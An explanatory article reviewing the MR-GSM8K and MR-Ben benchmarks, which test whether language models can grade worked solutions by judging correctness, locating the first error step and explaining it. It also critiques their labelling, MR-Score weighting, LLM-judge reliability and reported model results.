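# MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben: benchmarks that ask language models to grade solutions instead of solving problems

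## The grading task and how the two datasets were made

MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben are benchmarks that ask large language models to grade solutions, whereas most benchmarks ask them to answer questions. Each gives the model being tested a question and a worked solution written by a language model. The model must decide whether the solution is correct and, if it is not, identify the first wrong step and explain the mistake. Zhongshen Zeng, Jiaya Jia and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and partner institutions built both benchmarks, and they call the skill being tested meta-reasoning, which means reasoning about a given piece of reasoning. They released MR-GSM8K, which covers grade-school mathematics, in December 2023, and MR-Ben, which covers seven subjects, in June 2024.

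### Why grade solutions instead of answers

GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems, became a standard test of whether a language model could handle arithmetic in several steps. By 2023 the leading models scored above 80% on it, which made it hard to tell good models from mediocre ones. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also criticized how GSM8K is scored. Models now usually write out their working before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought, but the score depends only on the last number, so a solution with a wrong step in the middle gets full marks if the final answer is correct.

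They also suspected leakage, since test questions can end up in the text that companies use to train their models. As evidence, they cite a 2023 experiment by Keiran Paster, in which some models with top scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, did unexpectedly badly on a newly released Hungarian high-school exam.

Grading addresses the first of these complaints directly, but it only partly addresses leakage. Many of the problems in MR-GSM8K come unchanged from GSM8K, and any solution with a wrong final answer counts as incorrect. A model that has memorised the right answer can therefore make many of the correct-or-incorrect judgements by checking only the final answer. It can't use the memorised answer to identify which step went wrong or why, so the argument for robustness rests mostly on those parts of the task.

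Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare *MR-Ben* with three earlier datasets that label individual solution steps. PRM800K, from Hunter Lightman and colleagues in 2023, has solutions to MATH problems with every step marked positive, neutral or negative. BIG-Bench Mistake contains 2,186 items from five symbolic-reasoning tasks and tests whether a model can find the error. MR-MATH, released in April 2024, between the two benchmarks described here, takes 459 questions from MATH and adds a written explanation of the first wrong step. All three cover only mathematics or logic, and MR-Ben was meant to go beyond those subjects.

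### One item, in three forms

The MR-GSM8K paper illustrates the task with a question about how much change an electronics seller should get after buying five phones at $700 each and handing over $4,000. The model under test receives this question and a solution in numbered steps, without an answer key. Together, the question and solution form a question-solution pair, the basic unit of both benchmarks. In the paper's example, the solution begins with 5 × 700 = 3,500 and ends with 3,500 − 4,000 = 500. The final answer of $500 is correct, but the last step subtracts in the wrong order, which would give −500.

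Zeng and colleagues prompt the model to act as a grade-school mathematics teacher and go through the solution step by step. The model then fills in a final judgement ("correct" or "wrong"), the number of the first error step, and an analysis of that error. For a correct solution, the last two fields read "N/A". The paper prints GPT-4's reply to the phone item, which judges the solution wrong and places the first error at step 3, explaining that change cannot be negative. This reply is an example of the format, not the official label. The printed solution omits the wording of steps 2 and 3, and the visible backwards subtraction is in step 4.

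The same problem also appears in two altered forms. One adds the sentence "Let's write a program", so that the solution is a few lines of code. The other is a reversed question, which hides one of the inputs and states the original answer. For example, if the buyer hands over $X and the change is 500, what is X? Reversed questions average 62 words, compared with 47 for the originals, and their solutions average 11.3 steps, compared with 7. Zeng and colleagues included them because language models often handle a relation well in one direction and badly in the other.

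### Making MR-GSM8K

All the solutions came from MetaMath-7B, a small open model trained on mathematics problems. The team ran it at temperature 1, which adds considerable randomness to the choice of each word, because the output at that setting was decent overall but contained subtle mistakes. They aimed for about half the solutions to be correct, and the final dataset has 1,428 correct solutions and 1,571 incorrect ones. Of these 2,999 question-solution pairs, 1,418 use original questions, 1,359 use reversed questions and 222 use code questions, so the code questions have little effect on any overall figure.

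Human annotators supplied the labels. A solution whose final answer differs from the reference answer is automatically marked incorrect. If the answers match, an annotator reads the whole solution and decides whether its reasoning is sound. Each line of the solution is a step, and each step is positive, neutral or negative. The correct answer can still be reached after a positive or neutral step, but a negative step departs from the path to it. The first negative step is the first error step. Under the annotation manual, errors include miscalculations (such as 11 × 11 = 133), wrong formulas, dropped minus signs and misreadings of the problem. Harmless redundant or repetitive steps do not count as errors.

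Annotators then wrote the error reason, an explanation of what was wrong with that step and what it should have been. The instructions in the manual were to include every plausible view of the mistake, because a model may word the same mistake differently and a person or program will later have to compare the two descriptions.

To join the panel, candidates read the manual, watched a demonstration video and labelled a trial set. Two annotators labelled every item independently, and one of four supervisors, including the first author, settled disagreements about correctness or the position of the error. A random half of the items went through a second check, and the authors inspected about 10% at the end. This is careful work by the standards of such datasets, but double labelling is a better check on the step number than on the error reason, which has no single correct wording to compare.

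MR-GSM8K changed somewhat before it was published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its early name, DiagGSM8K, still appears in the heading of a prompt in the final paper's appendix. One appendix table also divides by an older count of 1,573 incorrect solutions, while the main text has 1,571. The list of models tested changed more. The final versions of both papers include OpenAI's o1 models, which date from September 2024, so some of the results are much newer than the data.

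### Making MR-Ben

MR-Ben uses the same task but covers more subjects, with 5,975 question-solution pairs. The questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with questions from high-school to professional level. Logic questions come from LogiQA, also multiple-choice, and coding questions come from MHPP, where the answer is a short program. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Mistral's Mistral-Medium wrote the solutions in early 2024, again at temperature 1. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to analyse each option in turn. This affects the labels, because a model can pick the right letter and still say something false about another option.

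Annotators for MR-Ben also wrote a correction of the faulty step, a field that MR-GSM8K did not have. Models under test are not scored separately on their own corrections. GPT-4-Turbo, used in place of a human marker, is given the annotators' correction as a reference when it judges whether a model's error reason is acceptable.

Labelling the harder questions required a larger operation. An annotation company recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree and selected them by a trial in each subject. Fourteen quality controllers monitored the work weekly, and four "meta controllers" supervised them. As before, two people labelled each item and a controller settled any disagreement. Annotators who had not worked on the first round then reviewed every item, mainly to check that different solutions to the same problem were labelled consistently. The meta controllers checked a 10% sample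 of the items.

Zeng and colleagues describe the result as balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. By subject it is anything but.

| Subject | Pairs | Correct solutions | Average steps | Average first error step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 918 | 16.2% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Medicine | 828 | 31.0% | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Coding | 238 | 31.1% | 32.5 (lines) | 14.0 (lines) |
| Chemistry | 848 | 45.0% | 5.6 | 3.0 |
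| Physics | 667 | 47.8% | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Logic | 1,441 | 51.1% | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Biology | 1,035 | 59.6% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| All | 5,975 | 40.3% | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The bottom row of the table gives plain averages of the seven subject figures. For the share of correct solutions, this makes little difference: the plain average is 40.3%, and weighting by the number of pairs gives about 42%. The other columns are distorted more. The average solution length is given as about 9.5 steps, but six of the subjects have between five and seven. Coding raises the average because every line of code counts as a step, although it supplies only 4% of the items.

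Mathematics is the outlier. A grader that rejected every mathematics solution without reading it would be right 84% of the time, but in biology it would be wrong more than half the time. MR-Ben acknowledges the skew and suggests that intricate arithmetic or ambiguous problem statements may explain it. Any interpretation of scores for the correct-or-incorrect judgement has to account for this skew. Solution length also gives graders a weak clue, since longer solutions are slightly less likely to be correct in coding, chemistry and mathematics (correlations between −0.12 and −0.20) and slightly more likely to be correct in medicine.

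### Which step is the first wrong one?

Labelling only the first error spares annotators from judging later steps that depend on it. Suppose step 3 gives 90 where it should give 99, and step 4 correctly subtracts 72 from 90. Step 4's arithmetic is right but its result is wrong, so two careful annotators could disagree about how to mark it. Labelling only the first error also gives a single step number that a program can check against the model's reply.

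The location of the first error can still be debatable. In a sample problem from the MR-GSM8K paper, Chester eats three eggs a day for 30 days and then five a day for another 30, so he needs 20 dozen eggs. The code solution begins by setting a variable for "months eating 3 eggs" to 2. The annotators marked step 1 as the first error because the problem allows only 30 days at that rate. But the program doesn't use the variable until step 7, where the formula for the total multiplies it by 30. Before that step, the program could still have ignored the variable and printed 20. If the rule is read literally, a step is negative once the right answer is out of reach, which makes step 7 at least as good a choice. A model that named step 7 would lose the mark for locating the error even though it had found the fault.

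The rule is even harder to apply to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The phone solution reaches $500, so no step in it can have put $500 out of reach. Annotators have to judge instead whether each step is valid in itself. That standard is reasonable, and catching these solutions is much of the purpose of the grading task, but it is not the definition in the papers. Zeng and colleagues concede in *MR-Ben* that an error of this kind can be trivial for the answer at hand, but argue that it could become serious if the question changed slightly.

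In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later added labels that cover more than the first error. They drew 100 pairs at random from MR-GSM8K, half with correct solutions and half with incorrect ones, and had three mathematics-education experts label every step for relevance and coherence. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent if it follows from the steps before it. The resulting dataset, MRa-GSM8K, appeared in October 2025 with a companion set drawn from MR-MATH.

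Do and colleagues found that some solutions with a correct final answer contain several wrong steps. They grouped solutions by final answer, so this group includes solutions that the original annotators had already rejected for bad reasoning. The finding therefore supports the original complaint about answer-only scoring, but it doesn't prove that MR-GSM8K's "correct" labels are unreliable. The exact number of wrong steps is weaker evidence because it depends on how one treats the steps after the first error, which the first-error rule was meant to avoid having to decide.

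The new labels also show that solutions marked "incorrect" differ widely. Most correct solutions were relevant and coherent throughout, but a substantial share of the incorrect ones also had at least one of these qualities. Do and colleagues report that incorrect solutions with both qualities reached the right final answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the other incorrect solutions. The caption of their chart instead describes the percentages as the shares of solutions with right and wrong final answers that had both qualities. Under either reading, incorrect solutions with both qualities were more likely to reach the right answer, but the percentages are rough because the sample had only about 50 incorrect solutions. MR-GSM8K gives the same verdict to a sensible solution with one slip and to one that strays from the problem, so only the error reason distinguishes them.

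MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben list nearly the same limits. All questions are in English. The method needs work that divides into steps that can each be judged right or wrong, so it probably would not suit the humanities or sociology, where a marker judges an essay as a whole. The mistakes also come from only a few models, MetaMath-7B in MR-GSM8K and three general-purpose models in MR-Ben, and other models and people may make different ones.

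## How a model's grading is scored

MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben score each reply in a fixed order. A program first compares the verdict with the human label. If the solution is incorrect and the model rejected it, the program checks the number of the first error step. A person or a second language model reads the explanation only if that number is also right. A model that accepts an incorrect solution thus loses all three marks, and a model that names the wrong step gets no mark for even a good explanation. In the egg problem, a model that named step 7 would lose both the step mark and the explanation mark.

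### The formulas

Four counts describe the verdicts. In both papers "positive" means a correct solution. A true positive (TP) is a correct solution that the model accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct solution that it rejects. A true negative (TN) is an incorrect solution that it rejects, and a false positive (FP) is an incorrect solution that it accepts. The acceptance rate is TP / (TP + FN) and the rejection rate is TN / (TN + FP). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

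MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels, 0 for guessing and −1 for total disagreement. Both benchmarks count negative values as 0, and their results tables show all scores multiplied by 100.

Plain accuracy would give too high a score to a model that gives the same verdict every time, such as one that rejects every mathematics solution in MR-Ben. Such a model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 by convention, because the formula divides by zero. Zeng and colleagues had seen some specialised mathematics models behave this way, and they preferred MCC to balanced accuracy and the usual F1 score because its values spread over a wider range.

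The other two measures look only at incorrect solutions:

Step accuracy = incorrect solutions with the right first error step / all incorrect solutions

Reason accuracy = incorrect solutions with the right step and a right explanation / all incorrect solutions

MR-Score is the weighted sum:

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy

The published papers print this formula with letters in place of the numerical weights. The weights appear in an early version of the MR-GSM8K paper, where Zeng and colleagues justify them by the difficulty of the three tasks. These weights reproduce the published MR-GSM8K scores and all seven MR-Ben subject scores for Meta's Llama3-70B when prompted without worked examples. For GPT-4-Turbo, however, they give chemistry, logic and coding scores 2 to 3 points below the printed ones.

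The team chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 and looking for those that spread the tested models' scores furthest apart. Several combinations did this equally well on MR-Ben, and Zeng and colleagues deliberately took the one that gave the most weight to the harder tasks. This is a reasonable way to make a leaderboard easy to read, but some of the spread comes from tuning the score on those same models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that grading separates models better than answering does.

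### One score worked through

In the zero-shot setting of MR-GSM8K, which provides no worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 69.5% of the 1,428 correct solutions, or about 992, and rejected the other 436. It rejected 91.8% of the 1,571 incorrect solutions, or about 1,442, and accepted the other 129. These counts give an MCC of 63.3, which matches the published score.

GPT-4-Turbo caught nearly all of the 1,571 incorrect solutions, but in almost half of those cases it identified the wrong step. It named the right step for 48.8% of the 1,571 (about 767) and also gave an acceptable explanation for 46.3% (about 727). Its MR-Score is therefore 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 50.5.

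A "positive" here is a correct solution, although in a test for errors one would expect it to be an error found. With that other meaning, GPT-4-Turbo's two rates would give an MCC of 62.4 instead of 63.3. The results for Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rule it out. Llama3-8B has a true positive rate of 3.2% and a step accuracy of 29.1%, and it could not have located the error in 29.1% of the incorrect solutions if it had rejected only 3.2% of them.

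### False alarms cost very little

Step and reason accuracy carry 80% of the weight in the MR-Score, and neither changes when a model rejects a correct solution, so this mistake lowers the score only through MCC. If GPT-4-Turbo had accepted all 436 of the correct solutions that it rejected, its MCC would have risen from 63.3 to about 92, but its MR-Score would have risen by less than 6 points. A grader that rejected every solution but found and explained every real error would have an MCC of 0 and an MR-Score of 80, well above any model in the MR-GSM8K paper. Neither paper makes these calculations, but they follow directly from the formula.

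Llama3-8B rejected nearly everything, including 98.3% of incorrect solutions and all but 3.2% of correct ones. It therefore barely distinguished the two, and its MCC is 5.1. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, accepted 70.4% of correct solutions and rejected 51.7% of incorrect ones, for an MCC of 22.5. Yet Llama3-8B has the higher MR-Score, 17.2 against 15.3, because rejecting so many solutions gave it a chance to name the right step in nearly every incorrect one. Moving 0.1 of the weight from reason accuracy to MCC would put Haiku narrowly ahead.

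Zeng and colleagues argue that small changes in the weights matter little because models keep roughly the same order on all three measures, but their breakdown of MR-Ben has a clear exception. DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small programming model, has a much lower average zero-shot MCC than Llama3-70B (7.5 against 39.1) but higher step accuracy (20.1 against 16.9). Llama3-70B is ahead again on reason accuracy, 12.7 to 5.4. Reason accuracy therefore helps screen out lucky guesses at the step number, though it can't screen out false alarms.

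The same weakness affects comparisons over time. In the early version of MR-GSM8K, GPT-3.5 accepted 78.8% of correct solutions and rejected 39.5% of incorrect ones. In the published version, it accepted 16.3% and rejected 93.8%. Its MCC fell from 19.8 to 16.2, while its MR-Score more than doubled, from 9.7 to 22.6. Among the incorrect solutions it rejected, it named the right step 29% of the time in the first run and 33% in the second, so most of the gain in step accuracy came from rejecting more solutions. When it named the right step, its explanations also passed more often in the second run. The team used the same prompt in both runs but lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0, and the version of GPT-3.5 may also have been different.

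### A prompt that expects errors

The wording of the prompt may encourage false alarms. In MR-GSM8K, the prompt tells the model to look for errors and misunderstandings "that led to the incorrect solution", although nearly half the solutions are correct. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions that follow allow a verdict of "correct" and some models accepted most of the correct solutions under this prompt. MR-GSM8K does not report a test with neutral wording, so it is hard to say how much of Llama3-8B's behaviour comes from poor judgment and how much from following a leading instruction.

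An MR-Score depends on the prompt as well as the model. The team tried several templates for the early version and found that asking models to solve the problem first made them more likely to agree with the solution they were given. With MR-Ben, removing the line that asks for an analysis of the solution brought scores close to zero, because models then gave a verdict without working through the steps. Zeng and colleagues also report that a one-sentence hint that the solution is wrong can sharply improve results.

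### GPT-4-Turbo as judge of the explanations

Half of MR-Score depends on the models' explanations, and GPT-4-Turbo scored these for most published results because human scoring would have taken too long. MR-Ben tested 23 models on about 6,000 items, which could have produced 138,000 explanations, and a single one in coding or chemistry could take a person more than ten minutes to score.

For MR-GSM8K, human experts also marked 1,668 explanations by seven models, all for solutions where the model had correctly located the error. GPT-4-Turbo's marks matched theirs in 82% of cases, but its errors were mostly in one direction.

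| Experts' mark | Explanations | GPT-4-Turbo passed | GPT-4-Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,042 | 960 | 82 |
| Wrong | 626 | 218 | 408 |

It failed 8% of the good explanations and passed 35% of the bad ones. Overall it passed 1,178 explanations, 13% more than the experts did.

Zeng and colleagues give several reasons for using a judge to score explanations. The judge is given the human label and the reference explanation, so it only has to compare two descriptions of an error, which is easier than finding the error. Weak models rarely locate the error, so few of their explanations reach the judge. They also argue that the weighting makes the judge's mistakes negligible for strong models. This last argument is odd, since explanations have the largest weight of the score's three parts.

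Hand and machine marking rank the seven models in the same order. GPT-4, in an older version than the one worked through above, scores 0.495 by hand and 0.512 by machine. But machine marking raised some models' counts of accepted explanations more than others'. GPT-4's count rose from 677 to 732, or 8%. Claude 2's rose by 21%, and that of a Llama-2 model that the team had trained on grading examples rose by 40%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 73. This widened the trained Llama-2's lead over GPT-3.5 from 0.8 points to 2.1 on the 100-point scale. Machine marking is good enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, but a gap of a point or two between models could be due to the marking method.

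GPT-4-Turbo also marks its own explanations, which it could favour. On MR-GSM8K, it passed 95% of its own explanations where it had identified the right step, compared with 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, so the published figures show no clear favouritism. Having people mark GPT-4-Turbo's explanations would be a better test.

For MR-Ben, the team checked the judge on 100 explanations and agreed with it on 92. Agreement was complete in biology and medicine and lowest in mathematics, at 10 out of 13. The overall rate is higher than the 82% in MR-GSM8K, but it combines agreement on good explanations with agreement on bad ones. In a larger sample of 1,436 explanations, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, passed 86%. If the true share of good explanations is close to that, a judge that passed everything would agree with the team almost as often.

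Zeng and colleagues gave the same 1,436 explanations to two other judges, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and each passed about 90%. They estimate that the choice of judge changes MR-Score by less than 1%, which is plausible for the benchmark as a whole. The judges differed more on coding, where GPT-4-Turbo passed 83 of 138 explanations and the other two passed 100 and 99. For a model that locates half of the coding errors, that gap would change its MR-Score in coding by about 3 points. They also report only totals, so two judges could have passed the same number of explanations but disagreed about which ones to pass.

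In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) ran both benchmarks with the original scoring script but used a different judge, GPT-4o, to mark the explanations. They had found that GPT-4o agreed with people 97 to 100% of the time on samples from four other datasets. But those datasets ask for answers to questions, and recognising a right answer is easier than deciding whether two explanations of a mistake match. Small differences between their scores and the original ones therefore may not reflect differences between the models.

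In the early version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues urged large technology companies to publish hand-marked results when reporting MR-GSM8K scores. This was good advice because the judge accepted many bad explanations.

### What F1 would change

ProcessBench, a later benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, uses a score that makes false alarms expensive. It takes accuracy on incorrect solutions, where the model must name the first wrong step, and accuracy on correct solutions, where the model must report no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

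F1 = 2 × (accuracy on incorrect × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on incorrect + accuracy on correct)

In MR-GSM8K, F1 is the harmonic mean of step accuracy and the acceptance rate, whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't make up for rejecting good solutions by finding more errors in bad ones. Llama3-8B, for example, has a step accuracy of 29.1 and an acceptance rate of 3.2, which gives an F1 of 5.8.

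| Grader | Acceptance rate | Step accuracy | MCC | MR-Score | F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 48.8 | 63.3 | 50.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 17.2 | 22.5 | 15.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 | 29.1 | 5.1 | 17.2 | 5.8 |
| Imaginary grader that rejects everything but finds and explains every error | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Haiku now scores almost five times as high as Llama3-8B, and the imaginary grader drops from 80 to 0. This order makes more sense for anyone who wants to use a model to check work, because if the model objects to everything, a person still has to check all of it.

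F1 also needs no judge, since a program can check both inputs, but it ignores explanations. In the hand-marked sample from MR-GSM8K, 626 of the 1,668 explanations were wrong even though the model had named the right step, and F1 would give full credit for all of them. Reporting F1 next to reason accuracy would address both problems, and the MR-GSM8K results contain everything needed to do so. MR-Ben's breakdown by subject lists MCC, step accuracy and reason accuracy but no acceptance rates, so it doesn't show which models got their scores by rejecting too many solutions.

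## What the models got right and wrong

The best graders of 2024 were OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they reply. On MR-GSM8K, o1-preview scored 70.7 zero-shot (without worked examples), 20 points above GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives zero-shot MR-Scores for some of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested, all from 2023 and 2024. A dash means that the benchmark's results don't include that model.

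| Model | MR-GSM8K | MR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 70.7 | 58.9 |
| o1-mini | 69.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 45.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 23.5 | – |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.6 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.3 | 4.4 |
| MetaMath-70B | 0.0 | – |

These models were much closer together at solving GSM8K problems. In the early version of the MR-GSM8K paper, Zeng and colleagues noted that DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet nearly matched GPT-4 on GSM8K but trailed it by more than 20 points at grading. Srivastava and colleagues later found the same pattern in newer models: Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.7% and 83.5% of GSM8K problems but scored 11.0 and 24.2 on MR-GSM8K. Because accuracy and MR-Score measure different things, it is misleading to call the lower grading scores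 a drop in performance, as Zeng and colleagues do. Still, the models clearly differed more at grading than at solving.

Most of o1-preview's errors on MR-GSM8K were failures to locate the first wrong step. It accepted 89.3% of correct solutions and rejected 96.8% of incorrect ones, but it identified the first wrong step in only 68.3% of the incorrect ones. Some of the shortfall may come from debatable labels, like the one in the egg problem. Neither results table includes scores for human graders, so it's hard to say how much.

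On MR-Ben, logic was the hardest subject for ten of the twelve commercial models. For example, o1-mini scored 68.5 in mathematics and 30.7 in logic. Training on code did not help much with grading code. DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 8.4 in coding, while Phi-3, a much smaller general-purpose model from Microsoft, scored 9.1.

The models' written analyses of MR-GSM8K solutions also contained elementary mistakes. Some models denied that 112 − 3x = 85 is equivalent to 112 − 85 = 3x. Others confused units, for example by adding a speed of 5 km/h to a time of 3 hours. Many overlooked simple arithmetic errors.

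Zeng and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of "System 2" thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate reasoning. They suspect the cause is training only on correct solutions, which teaches a model to imitate them but not to recognise where another solution goes wrong. But a model could also score badly because it ignores the reply format, favours one verdict or can't solve the problem itself.

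### Maths models that kept solving the problem

The scores near zero are poor evidence about reasoning, because the models that got them mostly failed to grade at all. MetaMath-70B accepted 7.8% of correct solutions and rejected 0.3% of incorrect ones. It would have had to be wrong almost every time to score this low while always giving a verdict, so it probably gave few usable verdicts. Zeng and colleagues say it could not follow the grading instructions, with or without worked examples.

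Worked examples lowered the scores of other maths-tuned models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's score fell from 11.6 to 0.1 when the prompt included three of them, because it went back to answering the question instead of grading the solution. Zeng and colleagues conclude that narrow training on GSM8K-style problems teaches a model mathematical reasoning only superficially. But the training may instead have damaged the models' ability to follow any other instruction. In that case, MetaMath-70B's score of 0 doesn't show whether it could have recognised an error.

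The team also tested whether training on grading examples would help. They trained Llama2-70B on the GSM8K training problems plus about 9,000 grading examples, 5,000 with incorrect solutions and 4,000 with correct ones. GPT-4 made the incorrect solutions by inserting an error at a random step of a correct solution and continuing from there. Experts checked a sample of the examples and found more than 90% accurate.

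The trained model scored only 10.5 on MR-GSM8K when human experts marked its explanations. MetaMath-70B, which started from the same base model but learned only from solved problems, scored 1.3 under the same marking. Grading examples therefore seem to have helped, as the paper's explanation would predict. But the trained model still barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones (its MCC was 5.8), so much of the gain probably came from giving verdicts in the right format. The experiment also doesn't show how well such training could work at best, since the errors GPT-4 invented may differ from the natural errors in the benchmark.

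The trained model located and correctly explained 99 errors, 35% of them in code or reversed questions. Zeng and colleagues consider this noteworthy because all the grading examples used original questions. But the skill transferred less well to reversed questions, where the model fully diagnosed only 3% of the errors, compared with about 9% in original questions and 11% in code questions.

### Leaning towards one verdict

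Most general-purpose models followed the format, but many gave one verdict far more often than the other, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt could reverse this bias. The few-shot prompt for MR-GSM8K contained two correct solutions and one incorrect solution, each with its grading. In each cell of the table, the first number is the result without examples and the second is the result with all three.

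| Model | MR-Score | MCC | Rejection rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.3 → 4.9 | 22.5 → 16.7 | 51.7 → 8.1 | 70.4 → 99.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 23.5 → 20.8 | 30.0 → 36.5 | 89.8 → 44.8 | 35.1 → 88.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.6 → 17.9 | 16.2 → 25.5 | 93.8 → 65.7 | 16.3 → 59.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 38.3 → 34.2 | 51.3 → 56.4 | 83.0 → 66.0 | 67.6 → 89.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.5 → 53.0 | 63.3 → 67.2 | 91.8 → 84.2 | 69.5 → 83.0 |
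| o1-preview | 70.7 → 70.3 | 86.6 → 80.8 | 96.8 → 95.6 | 89.3 → 84.4 |

Zeng and colleagues suspected that models were copying the two-to-one mix of the examples. To check, they gave three models prompts with two, one or no correct solutions among the examples. They report a strong correlation between the mix and the verdicts. The mix clearly mattered, but the models did not all copy it, since Llama3-70B shifted in one direction while Phi-3 and Llama3-8B shifted in the other.

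Zeng and colleagues call this susceptibility a fundamental flaw, because a grader should judge each solution by its reasoning. They also suggest that it explains why models generally did worse with examples, but this is only partly right. For Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-70B, the examples made verdicts more accurate, as measured by MCC, while the MR-Score fell. These models rejected fewer solutions, so they had fewer chances to name a wrong step. On MR-Ben, one worked example changed the average scores of Llama3-70B and GPT-4-Turbo by less than 2 points, and adding more examples had no consistent effect.

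MR-Ben includes a more direct test of whether models are limited by their ability to judge whether a solution is correct. Zeng and colleagues gave models 100 incorrect solutions from each subject and told them the solutions were wrong. In a separate experiment, they asked models to review their own grading.

| Model | Right step, not told | Right step, told | MR-Score before review | MR-Score after review |
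|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 15.5 | 26.4 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.5 | 34.6 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.9 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 45.5 |

Llama3-70B could find many errors once it no longer had to decide whether there was one. Its rate of correct explanations also rose from 9.1% to 25.7%, so lucky guesses at the step number can't account for the whole gain. Luck may matter more for Llama3-8B, whose rate of correct explanations rose only from 6.6% to 11.9%. Outside coding, solutions average five to seven steps, so a blind guess at the step would be right about 15 to 20% of the time.

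Telling GPT-4-Turbo that a solution was wrong hardly helped. It still failed to identify the step that annotators had marked as the error in 58% of cases. So its main problem was finding the error, or perhaps matching the annotators' judgment of where it was.

This result is hard to reconcile with MR-Ben's review of 21 of GPT-4's failed gradings, in all of which GPT-4 had accepted an incorrect solution. MR-Ben suggests that models trained to follow instructions may defer to whatever is in the prompt, or that they may favour text written by models of their own family. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which belongs to GPT-4's family, wrote some of the solutions. But 21 cases are few, and on MR-GSM8K GPT-4-Turbo wrongly rejected solutions far more often than it wrongly accepted them. Whether a model is more likely to wrongly accept or wrongly reject solutions therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the material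 as well as the model.

Process reward models are trained to score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, found that they tend to overlook errors, while general language models tend to report too many.

### Asking models to check their own grading

In the self-review experiment, a model graded a solution, examined its own reply and then revised it, all without outside information. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues argued that language models generally can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Zeng and colleagues think their own results support this.

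Three of the four models fit the claim. Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B hardly changed, and GPT-4-Turbo gained 2.3 points. That gain is not much larger than the 1.5-point gap between two scores for Llama3-70B without any review (19.2 in the main results and 17.7 in this experiment).

Llama3-70B is the exception, with a gain of almost 10 points. Zeng and colleagues discount this gain because the model changed many of its decisions in both directions, which they see as inconsistency rather than better reasoning. But random changes would be unlikely to raise the score so much.

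The review may simply have made Llama3-70B reject more solutions, much as it would if told they might be wrong. Zeng and colleagues report that the model improved more at locating the error than at judging whether the solution was correct. That fits this explanation, because wrongly rejecting correct solutions doesn't lower step accuracy. Acceptance rates before and after the review would show whether the model rejected more solutions, but the paper doesn't give them. If this explanation is right, the gain is not good evidence of self-correction.

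### Slow reasoning or knowing the subject?

The main evidence for the System 2 explanation is that the o1 models lead both benchmarks. The early version of the MR-GSM8K paper, written before Zeng and colleagues tested o1, already criticised models' poor grasp of the range of possible solutions, but its abstract and introduction do not mention System 2. So the idea seems to have become prominent only after the o1 results.

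The o1 models differ from GPT-4-Turbo in their training as well as in how long they reason, so a cleaner test would vary the reasoning time of a single model. Models scored near zero on MR-Ben when they graded without writing an analysis, which shows that grading takes some step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker models did this reasoning too.

Slow reasoning did not put o1-mini ahead of GPT-4-Turbo in every MR-Ben subject. It was 24 points ahead in mathematics, 13 in physics and 11 in chemistry, but only about 1 point ahead in biology and coding, and 3 points behind in logic. o1-preview led GPT-4-Turbo in every subject, including by 12 points in logic. Longer reasoning may well help, but the uneven gains suggest that competence in the subject also matters.

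Someone who can't solve a problem is unlikely to spot a subtle error in another person's solution. In line with this, Zeng and colleagues found that most models graded high-school questions better than college ones. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, provides similar evidence from current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted one correction from almost all of its own calculations. When other worksheets omitted the same correction, three top-scoring models caught the error every time, while three weaker ones mostly missed it.

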